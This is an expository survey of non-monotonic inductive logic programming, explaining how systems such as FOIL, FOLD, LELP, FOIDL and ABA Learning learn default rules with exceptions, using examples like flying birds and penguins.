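# Learning default rules with exceptions through non-monotonic inductive logic programming

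## What is a default rule with exceptions, and why do ordinary rule learners miss it?

Non-monotonic inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from labelled examples, and those rules may have exceptions. The standard example is the rule that birds fly. It is strictly false, since penguins are birds and don't fly, but people can still use it because they treat it as a default rule, one that holds for a case unless something shows that the case is abnormal. Much everyday knowledge, including manners, works this way. Methods in this branch aim to learn both the default and the conditions under which it doesn't apply from data.

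The parent field, inductive logic programming (ILP), goes back to work by Stephen Muggleton in 1991. Most machine learning represents data as tables. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that ILP represents both the data and what it learns as logic programs, so a person can read the result.

### Facts, rules and examples

A logic program consists of facts and rules. A fact is about particular individuals. For example, `bird(tweety)` means that Tweety is a bird. A rule has a head and a body, separated by `:-`, which means "if". In `bird(X) :- penguin(X)`, the capital X stands for any individual, so the rule means that every penguin is a bird. A comma in the body means "and". Words such as `bird` and `penguin` are called predicates.

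An ILP task has background knowledge (the facts and rules that the learner receives beforehand), positive examples and negative examples. Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs*, use a task with four animals:

```
penguin(polly).   cat(kitty).
bird(et).         bird(tweety).
bird(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The predicate to learn is `fly`. The positive examples are Tweety and Et, who fly, and the negative examples are Polly and Kitty. The negative examples don't have to be written down, because under the closed-world assumption anything that isn't in the data or implied by it counts as false.

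The learner must find a hypothesis, a set of rules that, together with the background knowledge, implies every positive example and no negative one. It searches a hypothesis space, the set of rules it may propose. Without limits that space is infinite, so the user restricts it by choosing the predicates and the shapes a rule may have. With `bird`, `penguin` and `cat`, one variable and no negation, a rule for `fly` can have eight bodies, counting the empty one ("everything flies"). Most systems can use only the predicates they are given, so without `penguin` or a substitute for it, they cannot write an exception for penguins.

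### Negation as failure and answer sets

The rules so far are monotonic: adding a fact or a rule can add conclusions but never remove one. Defaults need something else, and logic programs get it from negation as failure. The condition `not p` holds when the program cannot prove `p`. Here is a small program that uses it:

```
bird(tweety).
bird(X) :- penguin(X).
ab(X)   :- penguin(X).
fly(X)  :- bird(X), not ab(X).
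```

The last line is the default. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, interpret it to mean that any bird can fly unless it is abnormal, and that we assume it is not abnormal until we can prove that it is. Nothing here proves `ab(tweety)`, so `fly(tweety)` follows. If we add the fact `penguin(tweety)`, the third line proves that Tweety is abnormal. The condition `not ab(tweety)` then fails, and we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, although we deleted nothing. Reasoning is "non-monotonic" when new information can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion.

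Negation as failure makes it less obvious what a program implies, because a conclusion may depend on the absence of another conclusion. The standard solution is the answer set, a stable set of conclusions. We test a candidate set by deleting every rule with a `not` condition that the candidate contradicts, removing the remaining `not` conditions, and deriving everything that follows from the rules that are left. If the result is exactly the candidate, it is an answer set. In the original program, suppose the candidate is that Tweety is a bird and flies. It does not include `ab(tweety)`, so the default becomes "Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird", and the derivation produces the same set. The candidate that Tweety is a bird and abnormal fails, because the default for Tweety is deleted and no remaining rule yields `ab(tweety)`. An answer set can include a bird's abnormality only if it can be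 derived from the rules.

The bird program has one answer set, but other programs have several or none. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) gives a program in which a tossed coin lands heads if it is not provably tails, and tails if it is not provably heads. This program has two answer sets for one coin and eight for three coins. The program `p :- not p` has none, because `p` could be derived only if `p` were absent.

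### What `ab` adds to a list of penguins

For the four animals, `fly(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X)` is correct and shorter than a default rule with a separate abnormality predicate, `ab`. The reason to use `ab` is that the list of exceptions may grow.

Marvin Minsky had used the flying bird to argue that logic was a poor language for common sense. In reply, John McCarthy (1982) observed in *A Bird Can Fly* that the rule "a bird that is not an ostrich can fly" immediately needs further qualifications for penguins, dead birds and birds with a cast on the wing. It also needs some that no one has thought of yet, so nobody can write them all into the rule in advance. McCarthy instead added a predicate meaning "prevented from flying" and a form of reasoning that assumes as few things are prevented from flying as the known facts allow. Ostriches, penguins and dead birds then each get their own line,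 and adding a newly discovered exception takes another line but doesn't change the default.

In a later draft, *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985), McCarthy called the predicate `ab` and tied it to one aspect of a thing at a time, so that a bird with abnormal flight is still presumed to have feathers. In that draft, calling an ostrich abnormal only stops the default from applying to it; the ostrich could still fly under another rule. A demonstration program on the site of SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, treats penguins and wounded birds as abnormal and needs a further line to conclude explicitly that abnormal things do not fly. The plain programs used here need no such line because, under the closed-world assumption, a bird does not fly unless some rule implies that it does.

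Khan and Belle (2025), in *Abnormal Predicates*, produced both forms from one dataset of seven kinds of birds and some dogs. Their first stage ran an existing rule learner that allows negation, and returned "a bird, and not a penguin, not an ostrich and not a dodo". Their second stage gathered the exceptions under one invented predicate:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab_bird(X).
```

Both rules fit the data. If a kiwi were added later, the first rule would be wrong until someone rewrote it, while the second would need only one more entry under `ab_bird`.

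### A penguin without negation

Without negation, the four-animal task has no good solution. The background knowledge implies nothing about Tweety except that it is a bird. Polly is a bird too, so any rule that covers Tweety by a general description also covers Polly. Of the eight possible rule bodies, the empty one covers all four animals, `bird` covers the two fliers and Polly, and the other six cover no fliers.

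The learner can narrow the rule if the vocabulary allows it. Given the extra fact that Tweety is a canary, it could propose that canaries fly, then add a rule for robins and another for thrushes. Each rule covers only a few birds, and a species missing from the data gets no rule. The learner can also list the fliers by name, `fly(tweety)` and `fly(et)`, which fits the training data perfectly but is useless for new birds. Or it can keep "birds fly" and misclassify Polly. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes the ILP systems of the time as taking one of the last two approaches, either listing the birds that fly or covering the positive examples without much regard for the negative ones also covered.

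Most ILP systems don't require a hypothesis to fit the examples perfectly, which is often sensible when the data are noisy. The widely used system Aleph, for example, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. With 95 flying birds and five penguins, "birds fly" scores 90. It would also score 90 if the five errors were a robin, two thrushes and two eagles mislabelled as flightless. The score reflects how many errors there are but not what they have in common, so it gives the learner no reason to look for a second rule.

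### FOIL's rule

Allowing negation is not enough by itself. FOIL, which Ross Quinlan introduced in 1990, permits negated conditions and treats them as negation as failure. It starts from the most general rule, "everything flies", and adds one condition at a time until the rule covers no negative example. Then it sets aside the positive examples that the rule covers and starts another rule for the rest. To choose a condition it mostly relies on information gain, which Quinlan (1996) defines in *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions* as

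$$k \times \big(I(n^+, n^-) - I(m^+, m^-)\big), \qquad I(a,b) = -\log_2 \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases the rule covers before we add the condition, $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the numbers it covers afterwards, and $k$ is the number of positive cases it covers both before and after. A condition has the highest gain when it excludes negative cases and keeps the positive ones. The first step on the four animals gives the following results.

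| Condition added to "everything flies" | Animals still covered | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `bird(X)` | tweety, et, polly | 0.83 |
| `not cat(X)` | tweety, et, polly | 0.83 |
| `not penguin(X)` | tweety, et, kitty | 0.83 |
| `penguin(X)`, `cat(X)` or `not bird(X)` | no flier | none |

It is a three-way tie. If FOIL takes `bird` first, only Polly remains to exclude, `not penguin` excludes her, and the result is the right rule. If it takes `not cat` first, then `bird` no longer gains anything, because the cat has already gone, and `not penguin` again completes the rule. This second result is the one that Shakerin and Gupta give for FOIL:

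```
fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).
```

The rule meets the learner's own standard, since it covers Tweety and Et and excludes Polly and Kitty. But if we add a rock called Henry, which is neither a cat nor a penguin, the rule implies that Henry flies. It implies the same of any object about which the program has no facts, because the program can't prove that the object is a cat or a penguin. Nothing in the rule's body describes a kind of thing that flies. The rule also treats cats and penguins alike, although only penguins are an exception. A cat is not a bird, so the default never applied to it.

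The failure is due to the data as much as to FOIL. Among these animals, "bird" and "not a cat" are true of the same three individuals, so no score computed from the examples could separate them. More birds would not help as long as cats were the only other animals. Quinlan was aware of the general problem that some conditions seem to discriminate only because the set of individuals is small. Adding a fifth animal that is neither bird nor cat and does not fly, such as a dog, would break the tie. `bird` would then gain 1.47 bits and each of the two negated conditions 0.64, and FOIL would go on to learn the correct rule. The example therefore shows only that a learner with negation can miss the default, not that it usually will.

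It also simplifies FOIL. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Induction of Logic Programs*, describe a limit on complexity, which is that encoding a rule may not take more bits than identifying the cases it covers. Identifying two animals among four takes about 2.6 bits, a limit so low that the full system might well reject both of the two-condition rules.

Even on better data, FOIL does not search separately for exceptions. It can negate `penguin` because somebody supplied that predicate, but it has no step that takes the birds wrongly covered by "birds fly" and looks for a description of them. Shakerin and Gupta's algorithm, FOLD, adds that step. It also allows only positive conditions while it looks for the default, so `bird` is the only candidate with any gain.

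### Exceptions, violations and noise

Polly is a counterexample to "birds fly". A counterexample is an observed case that contradicts a rule, for whatever reason. The reason is most of what matters with norms, which are rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, because people can break a norm while it stays in force.

Waiting in line is a convenient case. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, discuss a queue at a deli. A customer who has already been served and drops a spoon can probably fetch a new one without queuing again, and someone who only wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front. Someone who wants to buy a soda probably cannot, even though the soda might hold up the line no longer than the water. As a default with exceptions:

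```
must_wait(X) :- customer(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- replaces_dropped_spoon(X).
ab(X) :- wants_tap_water(X).
```

Suppose somebody records everyone who walks straight to the counter. The spoon and water cases are systematic exceptions, classes of counterexamples that share a describable condition and that a further rule can cover. A man who pushes in once for a soda is an isolated violation, and for the learner's purposes so is a woman recorded by mistake when she was only returning to her place, because neither case falls under a general condition. The term "noise" describes how the learner treats an example. The learner assumes the example is an error and either leaves it unexplained or lists it individually.

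The learner can therefore sort cases wrongly. If the vocabulary has no predicate for dropped cutlery, the learner treats the spoon cases as noise, however many there are. If the three people who pushed in last week all happened to wear red hats, it may produce an exception for red hats. A numerical test of how much a candidate exception explains can guard against the red-hat exception, but it cannot supply a missing predicate. The test also helps little if soda buyers push in every day. Those cases share a clear description, so a learner that has only the record of who went to the front could add `ab(X) :- wants_soda(X)`, even though everyone else in the line still thinks the soda buyers should have waited.

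## What forms can a learned exception take?

Besides the `ab` predicate, a learned exception can be a rule with the opposite conclusion, an earlier entry in an ordered list, an argument against an assumption, or a rule with a higher level of certainty. The choice of form affects what a learner can express and what data it needs.

To compare these forms, take the four animals from before and add a second penguin, Pia, and an imaginary super-penguin called Jet, who can fly:

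```
bird(tweety).        bird(et).
penguin(polly).      penguin(pia).
superpenguin(jet).   cat(kitty).
bird(X)    :- penguin(X).
penguin(X) :- superpenguin(X).
```

Tweety, Et and Jet fly, and Polly, Pia and Kitty do not. Penguins are an exception to "birds fly", and super-penguins are an exception to that exception.

### A new predicate behind `not`

Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton introduced closed-world specialisation around 1990, and Bain's *Experiments in Non-Monotonic Learning* followed in 1991. The method starts with an overly general rule produced by an ordinary learner. Here the rule is `fly(X) :- bird(X)`, which covers all five birds, two of them wrongly. The method adds a condition with a new predicate, `not ab1(X)`, and records the two exceptions as facts, `ab1(polly)` and `ab1(pia)`. The program then no longer draws the two wrong conclusions but keeps the rest.

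So far the program only lists its exceptions. To generalise them, the learner starts a new task in which `ab1` is the predicate to learn, Polly and Pia are the positive examples, and the birds that do fly are the negative ones. It finds that penguins are `ab1`. That rule wrongly covers Jet, so the method repeats the same step one level down:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- penguin(X), not ab2(X).
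ab2(X) :- superpenguin(X).
```

There can be any number of levels, and adding more doesn't change the default on the first line. FOLD, developed by Shakerin and colleagues, searches recursively for patterns in exceptions and produces programs with the same structure.

Drole and Kononenko observe that closed-world specialisation traditionally runs after the learner has chosen its rules, and they propose two ways of moving it into the search itself. Otherwise, a learner that rejects every rule with counterexamples will discard "birds fly" before specialisation can repair it. The basic method also cannot distinguish exceptions from errors. If somebody mislabels a robin as flightless, the robin becomes another `ab1` fact beside Polly and Pia. Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain addressed this problem in 1992.

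### A rule with the opposite conclusion

With `ab1`, the program never states that penguins don't fly. It only fails to prove that they do. Yannis Dimopoulos and Antonis Kakas proposed in 1995 to learn the exception as a rule of its own, using explicit negation. Unlike `not fly(X)`, `-fly(X)` is a conclusion that the program must prove. Since two rules can now contradict each other, the program also needs priorities between them:

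```
r1:  fly(X)  :- bird(X).
r2:  -fly(X) :- penguin(X).         r2 beats r1
r3:  fly(X)  :- superpenguin(X).    r3 beats r2
```

The procedure can use any classical rule learner that tolerates some negative examples. In the first round, the learner finds r1 from the animals that fly. Polly and Pia contradict r1, so they become the positive examples for the opposite conclusion in the second round, and the same learner finds r2. Jet contradicts r2, which leads to r3. Khan and Belle describe the approach as learning exceptions from patterns in the negative examples.

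Dimopoulos and Kakas proved that their algorithm converges asymptotically to the target concept as examples accumulate. This kind of result doesn't establish how many penguins the learner needs to see, so it provides little assurance when the dataset contains only six animals.

A person can understand each of these rules on its own, and the program can use "penguins don't fly" in further reasoning. But the program must also keep a list of priorities alongside the rules and extend it whenever a new rule contradicts an old one.

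Inoue and Kudoh (1997), in *Learning Extended Logic Programs*, combined explicit negation with an abnormality predicate. Their system, LELP, finds a general rule that covers the positive examples and turns it into a default. It then identifies the exceptions among the negative examples and generalises them into rules that cancel the default. To get exceptions to exceptions, it calls the same procedure again. For the six animals, a program of this kind looks as follows:

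```
fly(X)  :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
-fly(X) :- ab1(X).
ab1(X)  :- penguin(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X)  :- superpenguin(X).
```

This is the program that closed-world specialisation produced, with the second line added. `ab1` still cancels the default, but now it also supports the conclusion that Polly does not fly. The added line lets the program distinguish what is false from what is unknown. For a dog called Rex, it derives neither `fly(rex)` nor `-fly(rex)`, whereas the closed-world assumption would conclude that Rex does not fly. This is an advantage when the data are incomplete. The drawback is that LELP must be given real negative examples, because it can't treat every missing fact as one.

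### An earlier place in a list

FOIDL, a system from 1995, needs neither negation nor an abnormality predicate, because it relies on the order of the rules. In the programs that Mooney and Califf, in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, set out to learn, Prolog tries the rules from top to bottom. Each rule ends in a cut, written `!`, which prevents Prolog from going on to later rules once this one has applied. The six animals fit this form if we make the answer a second argument:

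```
fly(X, yes) :- superpenguin(X), !.
fly(X, no)  :- penguin(X), !.
fly(X, yes) :- bird(X), !.
fly(X, no)  :- !.
```

FOIDL builds such a list from the bottom up, placing each new rule above the earlier ones. Because a greedy search tends to find the most general rules first, the exceptions end up above the defaults.

The motive was FOIL's failure when Quinlan tried it on the past tense of English verbs. FOIL quickly found the rule "add -ed", but the irregular verbs were counterexamples, so it kept adding conditions and ended with more than 40 rules that together still missed the general pattern. It also could not express "does not end in e". Mooney and Califf compare this with the short list that an experienced programmer would write: if the verb ends in "eep", change that to "ept"; otherwise, if it ends in "y", change that to "ied"; otherwise, if it ends in "e", add "d"; otherwise, add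 "ed".

The list also shows that rules in this form are awkward to change, because their effect depends on their order. The list turns "play" into "plaied". A rule for verbs ending in "ay" would correct this if it stood above the rule for "y", but would have no effect below it. No rule except the first is true by itself, since "add -ed" means "add -ed to any verb that no earlier rule covers". A person who wants to add an exception by hand has to read the whole list to find the right place for it.

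FOIDL doesn't need explicit negative examples. It assumes that the training data include every correct output for each input they contain, so if the data pair "arise" only with "arose", any other output for "arise" counts as an error. FOIL had to generate negative examples under the closed-world assumption, by pairing each verb with the past tenses of the other verbs. Those pairs are poor counterexamples because a rule that the past tense is the verb plus some unspecified ending excludes nearly all of them but can't produce the past tense of a new verb.

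### An argument against an assumption

In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), a default is a rule with an assumption in its body. An assumption needs no proof, but every assumption has a contrary, and an argument that proves the contrary attacks every argument that uses the assumption. An exception is a case for which the contrary can be proved.

ABA Learning is a method for finding such rules. *ABA Learning via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2023) implements it with four operations, guided by an answer set solver. The first operation, rote learning, adds whatever the background knowledge cannot yet account for to the program as facts, such as that Tweety, Et and Jet fly. These facts fit the data but don't predict whether any other bird flies.

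Folding then generalises one fact at a time by running a deduction backwards. The background knowledge contains the fact that Tweety is a bird, so folding replaces the condition "X is Tweety" with "X is a bird". The new rule, that all birds fly, wrongly covers Polly and Pia. Assumption introduction repairs the rule by adding a condition, `normal1(X)`, whose contrary is `c_normal1(X)`. Rote learning lists the cases where the contrary must hold, `c_normal1(polly)` and `c_normal1(pia)`. Finally, subsumption deletes the facts about Et and Jet, since the general rule now covers both.

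The exceptions are still a list of names, so the procedure goes round again. Folding turns "X is Polly" into "X is a penguin", which wrongly grounds Jet, and a second assumption repairs that:

```
fly(X)       :- bird(X), normal1(X).
c_normal1(X) :- penguin(X), normal2(X).
c_normal2(X) :- superpenguin(X).
```

To run such a program on an answer set solver, De Angelis and colleagues translate each assumption into the failure to prove its contrary. If we replace `normal1(X)` with `not c_normal1(X)`, and do the same for `normal2`, we get the same program as closed-world specialisation except for the names, so the argumentative form doesn't change the conclusions in an example this simple.

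Their own example is more interesting because the exception concerns a relation between two people. A defendant is innocent on the assumption that he or she is not guilty, and the learner must work out what makes somebody guilty. Alex has testified against Mary, and Carol has testified against David and John. Mary is labelled innocent, and David and John are labelled not innocent. Folding first generalises David's case to the rule that anyone a witness has testified against is guilty. This rule would make Mary guilty too, so the learner adds an assumption about the pair of defendant and witness, with Mary and Alex as the only exception. Folding then uses the background fact that Alex is a liar to generalise the exception to any defendant whose accuser is a liar.

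One case was enough for that step because the definition of a solution requires the program to account for every example. The learner would therefore also look for an exception if Mary's label were a clerical error. Folding also involves a choice, because Alex is both a person and a liar. If the learner folds with `person`, it exempts every defendant with a human accuser and acquits David. De Angelis and colleagues call this choice the most critical issue for the implementation, and they limit the number of alternatives the implementation tries.

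*Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) describes a later version of the procedure that reuses an existing assumption where a rule has the same conditions. This guarantees that the procedure stops, but it may stop without a solution even when one exists. A variant keeps an exception as a bare fact when no generalisation of it works, and always finds a solution if there is one.

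Because ABA Learning invents its own assumptions, the user doesn't have to anticipate them. De Angelis and colleagues ran ten problems on their system and on ILASP. Like its forerunners XHAIL and ASPAL, ILASP searches only among rules that the user's vocabulary allows. On three problems, it reported that no solution existed, because the supplied predicates could not express one. When the researchers added the missing predicates by hand for one of these, ILASP found a solution in about 37 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for their own system. They gave ILASP the most direct encoding of each problem, so the comparison mainly shows how much the results depend on whether the user or the system supplies the predicates.

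### A higher level of certainty

Possibilistic logic gives every rule a level of certainty relative to the other rules. Only the order of the levels matters, so a scale such as "slightly, highly, extremely, absolutely" works as well as numbers. *Coping with Exceptions in Multiclass ILP Problems Using Possibilistic Logic* (Serrurier and Prade, 2005) uses these levels to learn rules with exceptions when there are several classes. In classical logic, "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" put a penguin in two classes at once. *Introducing possibilistic logic in ILP for dealing with exceptions* counts that as a mistake even though one of the classes is right.

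Suppose the levels are 0.4 for "birds fly", 0.7 for "penguins don't fly" and 0.9 for "super-penguins fly", and the facts about the animals are fully certain. A conclusion is as certain as the weakest rule or fact behind it, so the program concludes at level 0.4 that Polly flies and at level 0.7 that she doesn't. This contradiction invalidates everything at 0.4 or below, and the conclusion that she doesn't fly remains. For Jet, the contradiction invalidates everything at 0.7 or below, and "Jet flies" remains at 0.9. The levels serve the same purpose as Dimopoulos and Kakas's priorities, but on a single scale for the whole program.

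Because the rules share that single scale, the contradiction about flight can also block unrelated conclusions about Polly. If "birds have feathers" also has level 0.4, we can no longer conclude that she has feathers. McCarthy avoided this by tying each abnormality to a single aspect of a thing. In a possibilistic program, the rule about feathers needs a higher level than the rule about flight to keep the conclusion.

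Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, use levels only to grade conclusions. Their rules may also contain `not`, which decides whether a default applies. In their medical example, medicine A relieves vomiting with level 0.7 and medicine B with level 0.6, and a physician prescribes B if a vomiting patient has not taken A. The training examples are whole answer sets, two that the finished program must have and one that it must not have. From these, the learner can recover a missing rule, that the patient takes A if she has not taken B.

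These programs have no variables, which is their main limitation for defaults such as "birds fly". A rule about `bird` and `fly` concerns one unnamed individual, so the six animals would need six copies of it. The experiments also cover less than the theory, since Hu and colleagues tested only an implementation for ordinary programs, without levels, on randomly generated tasks.

### From a probability to a categorical default

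A learner can also start with a rule that holds most of the time. Khan and Belle use ProbFOIL, a probabilistic extension of FOIL, which might learn, for example, that birds fly with probability 0.96. Their method converts such a rule into one without a probability and treats the rule learner as a black box.

ProbFOIL normally penalises long rules, because conditions that add little to a rule's accuracy are often spurious. Khan and Belle set the threshold for this test to zero, so that ProbFOIL returns a long rule that lists every exception, like the earlier one about penguins, ostriches and dodos. Their code extracts the negated predicates, looks for a positive condition in the same rule that is true of all the exceptions, here `bird`, and names a new predicate after it, `ab_bird`. For each penguin, ostrich and dodo in the data, it adds a fact such as `ab_bird(4)`. ProbFOIL then runs again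 on the enlarged data and returns the default with `ab_bird`.

The new rule has probability one mostly because of how the method defines `ab_bird`. The second run has no information about birds that the first lacked. Because the new facts concern individual animals, a penguin added later has no `ab_bird` fact until someone supplies one or adds the general rule that penguins are abnormal. Khan and Belle include that rule when they outline the method, but the implementation they describe writes only the facts. They also assume complete and correct data. With the threshold at zero, the method would not prevent a wrong label from producing an exception.

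The learner can also choose the wrong category. If every bird in the data is alive, `alive` and `bird` are true of the same exceptions, so `ab_alive` is as good a name as `ab_bird`. Khan and Belle see no general solution except to hope that the data include a dead bird.

Unlike the other forms, this one doesn't provide exceptions to exceptions directly. On the six animals, the negated predicate would be `penguin`, so Jet would count as an abnormal bird and would fly only if ProbFOIL found a separate rule for super-penguins. Khan and Belle use "nested defaults" to mean reusing an abnormality predicate in a rule about something else. In one of their invented datasets, the flightless birds other than penguins come from Australia, and the learner found `australian(X) :- ab_bird(X), not penguin(X)`. Without `ab_bird`, it had to define Australian birds by excluding the other species one by one.

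### When two defaults conflict

Penguins are a kind of bird, so the rule about penguins should override the rule about birds. The Nixon diamond is the standard example of a conflict where neither group is a kind of the other. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The forms of exception differ in how they treat a Republican Quaker and in whether they need negative examples.

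| Form | Negative examples | A Republican Quaker |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world specialisation | Needed, but the closed-world assumption can supply them | The learner must make one group an exception to a rule about the other |
| Opposed rules with priorities | Needed, as examples for the opposite rule | If neither rule has priority, the program supports either conclusion but not both |
| LELP | Needed | With nearly equal numbers of examples on each side, LELP keeps both possibilities |
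| FOIDL | Not needed if the data include every correct output for each input | The earlier rule applies |
| ABA Learning | Needed | Either conclusion can stand, each in its own set of accepted arguments |
| Possibilistic rules of Serrurier and Prade | Examples of the other classes can serve | The more certain rule wins, and a tie leaves no conclusion |
| Possibilistic programs of Hu and colleagues | Needed, as whole answer sets | Two defaults that block each other give two answer sets |
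| Khan and Belle's method | Needed | The learner handles one target predicate at a time, so no opposite conclusion arises |

LELP's policy depends on how many examples support each conclusion. If 95 of 100 Quakers are pacifists, it makes sense to treat the other five as exceptions, but if only 52 are, treating the other 48 as exceptions would be arbitrary. When the numbers are very close, Inoue and Kudoh have LELP learn either a pair of parallel defaults, one for each conclusion, or nondeterministic rules. For example, one nondeterministic rule could make a Quaker a pacifist unless the program proves he is not, and a second could make him a non-pacifist unless the program proves he is. Such a program has one answer set for each possibility, like the program for the tossed coin.

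A program in ABA Learning can allow several outcomes, so the method needs a definition of what it means to fit the examples. Each outcome is a stable extension, the counterpart of an answer set. It is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. The 2023 version is cautious and requires a positive example to hold in every stable extension. The 2024 version is brave and requires only one stable extension that gets all the examples right.

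De Angelis and colleagues illustrate the brave version with five people. Two of them, A and B, are both Quakers and Republicans, and the only recorded difference between them is that A is a pacifist and B is not. Under the learned rules, a Republican is an abnormal Quaker if he is assumed to be a normal Republican, and that assumption fails if he is a normal Quaker. The rules therefore allow each man to be a pacifist or not, which gives four combinations. One of these matches the labels, so the brave learner accepts the rules.

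These rules fit the data without explaining why A and B differ, and they allow both answers for the next Republican Quaker. A cautious learner could not accept them, because it must separate A and B in every stable extension. The same facts hold for both, so any general rule treats them alike, and the learner could separate them only with a rule that names one of them.

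## How do FOLD-style algorithms learn a default and then its exceptions?

FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) changes FOIL in two ways. While searching for the default, it adds only positive conditions to the rule. When no positive condition improves the rule further, it treats the remaining counterexamples as a separate learning task. Shakerin and colleagues introduced FOLD in 2017, and several faster successors followed, most of them from the same group at the University of Texas at Dallas.

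### Finding the default and swapping the examples

Like FOIL, FOLD chooses conditions by information gain. A condition's gain is the number of positive examples it keeps, multiplied by the increase in log₂ of the fraction of covered examples that are positive.

In the original four-animal example, Tweety and Et fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat do not. FOLD starts from "everything flies", which covers two fliers and two non-fliers. Adding `bird` keeps both fliers and leaves one non-flier, so its gain is 2 × (log₂ 2/3 − log₂ 2/4), the same 0.83 bits as for FOIL. `penguin` and `cat` cover no fliers, so they gain nothing. FOLD can't yet use `not cat`, the condition that led FOIL to a rule under which rocks fly, so it adds `bird`.

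The rule now covers Tweety, Et and Polly, and no positive condition would improve it. At this point FOLD swaps the examples. Polly becomes the positive example, the two flying birds become the negative ones, and the algorithm calls itself to find out what distinguishes Polly. Kitty plays no part, because the default never covered her. In this inner task `bird` gains nothing, since all three animals are birds, but `penguin` gains 1 × (log₂ 1 − log₂ 1/3), or about 1.58, and covers neither flier. FOLD invents a predicate, uses `penguin` as its definition, and attaches its negation to the default:

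```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

In Shakerin and colleagues' walkthrough, the inner task has no negative examples. Taken literally, this would be a mistake, because the rule "everything is abnormal" would then fit perfectly. The description above follows a later version, FOLD-R++, which uses the fliers covered by the default as negative examples in the inner task.

When the inner call finds no condition with any gain, FOLD lists the unexplained examples by name. After completing a rule, FOLD, like FOIL, starts another for the remaining positive examples, so one program can contain several defaults with separate exceptions. Given birds and planes, for instance, it learned that planes fly unless damaged and that birds fly unless they are penguins.

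### Exceptions to exceptions

The inner call is a complete run of FOLD, so it can swap the examples again. If the rule for penguins wrongly covers some birds that fly, these become the positive examples one level further down. A dataset of mushrooms, which the learner has to classify as poisonous or edible, led Shakerin and colleagues to a program with exceptions at two levels:

```
poisonous(X) :- ring_type_none(X).
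poisonous(X) :- spore_print_color_green(X).
poisonous(X) :- gill_size_narrow(X), not ab2(X).
poisonous(X) :- odor_foul(X).
ab2(X) :- gill_spacing_crowded(X), not ab1(X).
ab2(X) :- odor_none(X), not ab0(X).
ab1(X) :- stalk_shape_enlarging(X).
ab0(X) :- population_clustered(X).
ab0(X) :- stalk_surface_below_ring_scaly(X).
```

The third rule is a default that mushrooms with narrow gills are poisonous. One exception is for mushrooms with no odour, and this exception has its own exceptions, for mushrooms that grow in clusters or have a scaly stalk below the ring. If a mushroom with narrow, widely spaced gills and no odour grows in a cluster, `ab0` holds, so the program can't prove `ab2` and the default classifies the mushroom as poisonous. If the same mushroom instead grows alone and has a smooth stalk, `ab0` fails, `ab2` holds, and the program classifies it as edible unless one of the other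 three rules for `poisonous` applies.

Shakerin and colleagues count four rules in this FOLD program, compared with the nine rules of two conditions each that Aleph or FOIL would need. Their count overstates the saving because it leaves out FOLD's five abnormality rules. With those included, both programs have nine rules, but FOLD's has 12 conditions and the other has 18.

FOLD doesn't always nest its exceptions where a person might. In the 2017 example with super-penguins, the learned program makes all penguins abnormal and adds a separate rule that super-penguins fly. It reaches the same conclusions as the nested program that closed-world specialisation would produce. The difference would matter if someone later wanted to add that an injured super-penguin can't fly. In the flat program, that exception would have to go in the separate rule, because adding it to the rule for birds would have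 no effect.

### What the theorems guarantee

Shakerin and colleagues prove three theorems about FOLD:

- It terminates on any finite set of examples.
- The program it learns covers no negative example (soundness).
- The program covers every positive example (completeness).

The termination proof shows that the sets of examples FOLD works on keep shrinking. Each finished rule covers at least one positive example that no earlier rule covered, so the outer loop must end. Adding a condition excludes some examples, so each inner call receives fewer than the call above it, and the nesting must also end. The other two theorems follow from the stopping conditions. FOLD finishes a rule only when the rule covers no negative examples, and finishes the program only when every positive example is covered.

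All three theorems concern only the training examples, so they do not guarantee that the program will classify new birds correctly. A program that lists every flier by name would satisfy them as well as one that describes birds and penguins, and FOLD falls back on such lists when it finds no pattern. The perfect fit that the theorems guarantee is a disadvantage when the data contain errors. If somebody mislabels a robin as flightless, soundness requires the program to reproduce the wrong label.

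Later members of the family lack this guarantee. FOLD-R++ stops when its latest rule covers none of the remaining positive examples, and leaves those examples unexplained. In *FOLD-RM*, Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022) prove only that their version terminates, and bound its running time, which in the worst case grows as $NM^3$ for $M$ examples and $N$ features. That worst case requires every rule to cover a single example and every condition to exclude a single one, and real runs are much faster.

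### From FOLD-R to CON-FOLD

The original FOLD works with categories such as "bird" and "penguin". FOLD-R, introduced in the same 2017 paper, also handles numeric features. For a feature such as temperature, it sorts the values in the data, tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, and compares the best one with the categorical conditions. On a set of 57 labour contracts, it learned that a contract is good if the first-year wage increase exceeds 2%, unless the contract provides no pension or no help with long-term disability. Two further rules covered contracts with generous holidays or health plans.

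Sorting and counting made FOLD-R slow, and FOLD-R++ speeds them up with running totals. Suppose the positive examples have the values 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 on some feature, and the negative examples have 1, 3 and 4. The running totals at the values 1 to 5 are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the positives and 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the negatives. The condition "at most 2" therefore covers three positives and one negative, and the learner can look up these counts for every threshold without going through the examples again.

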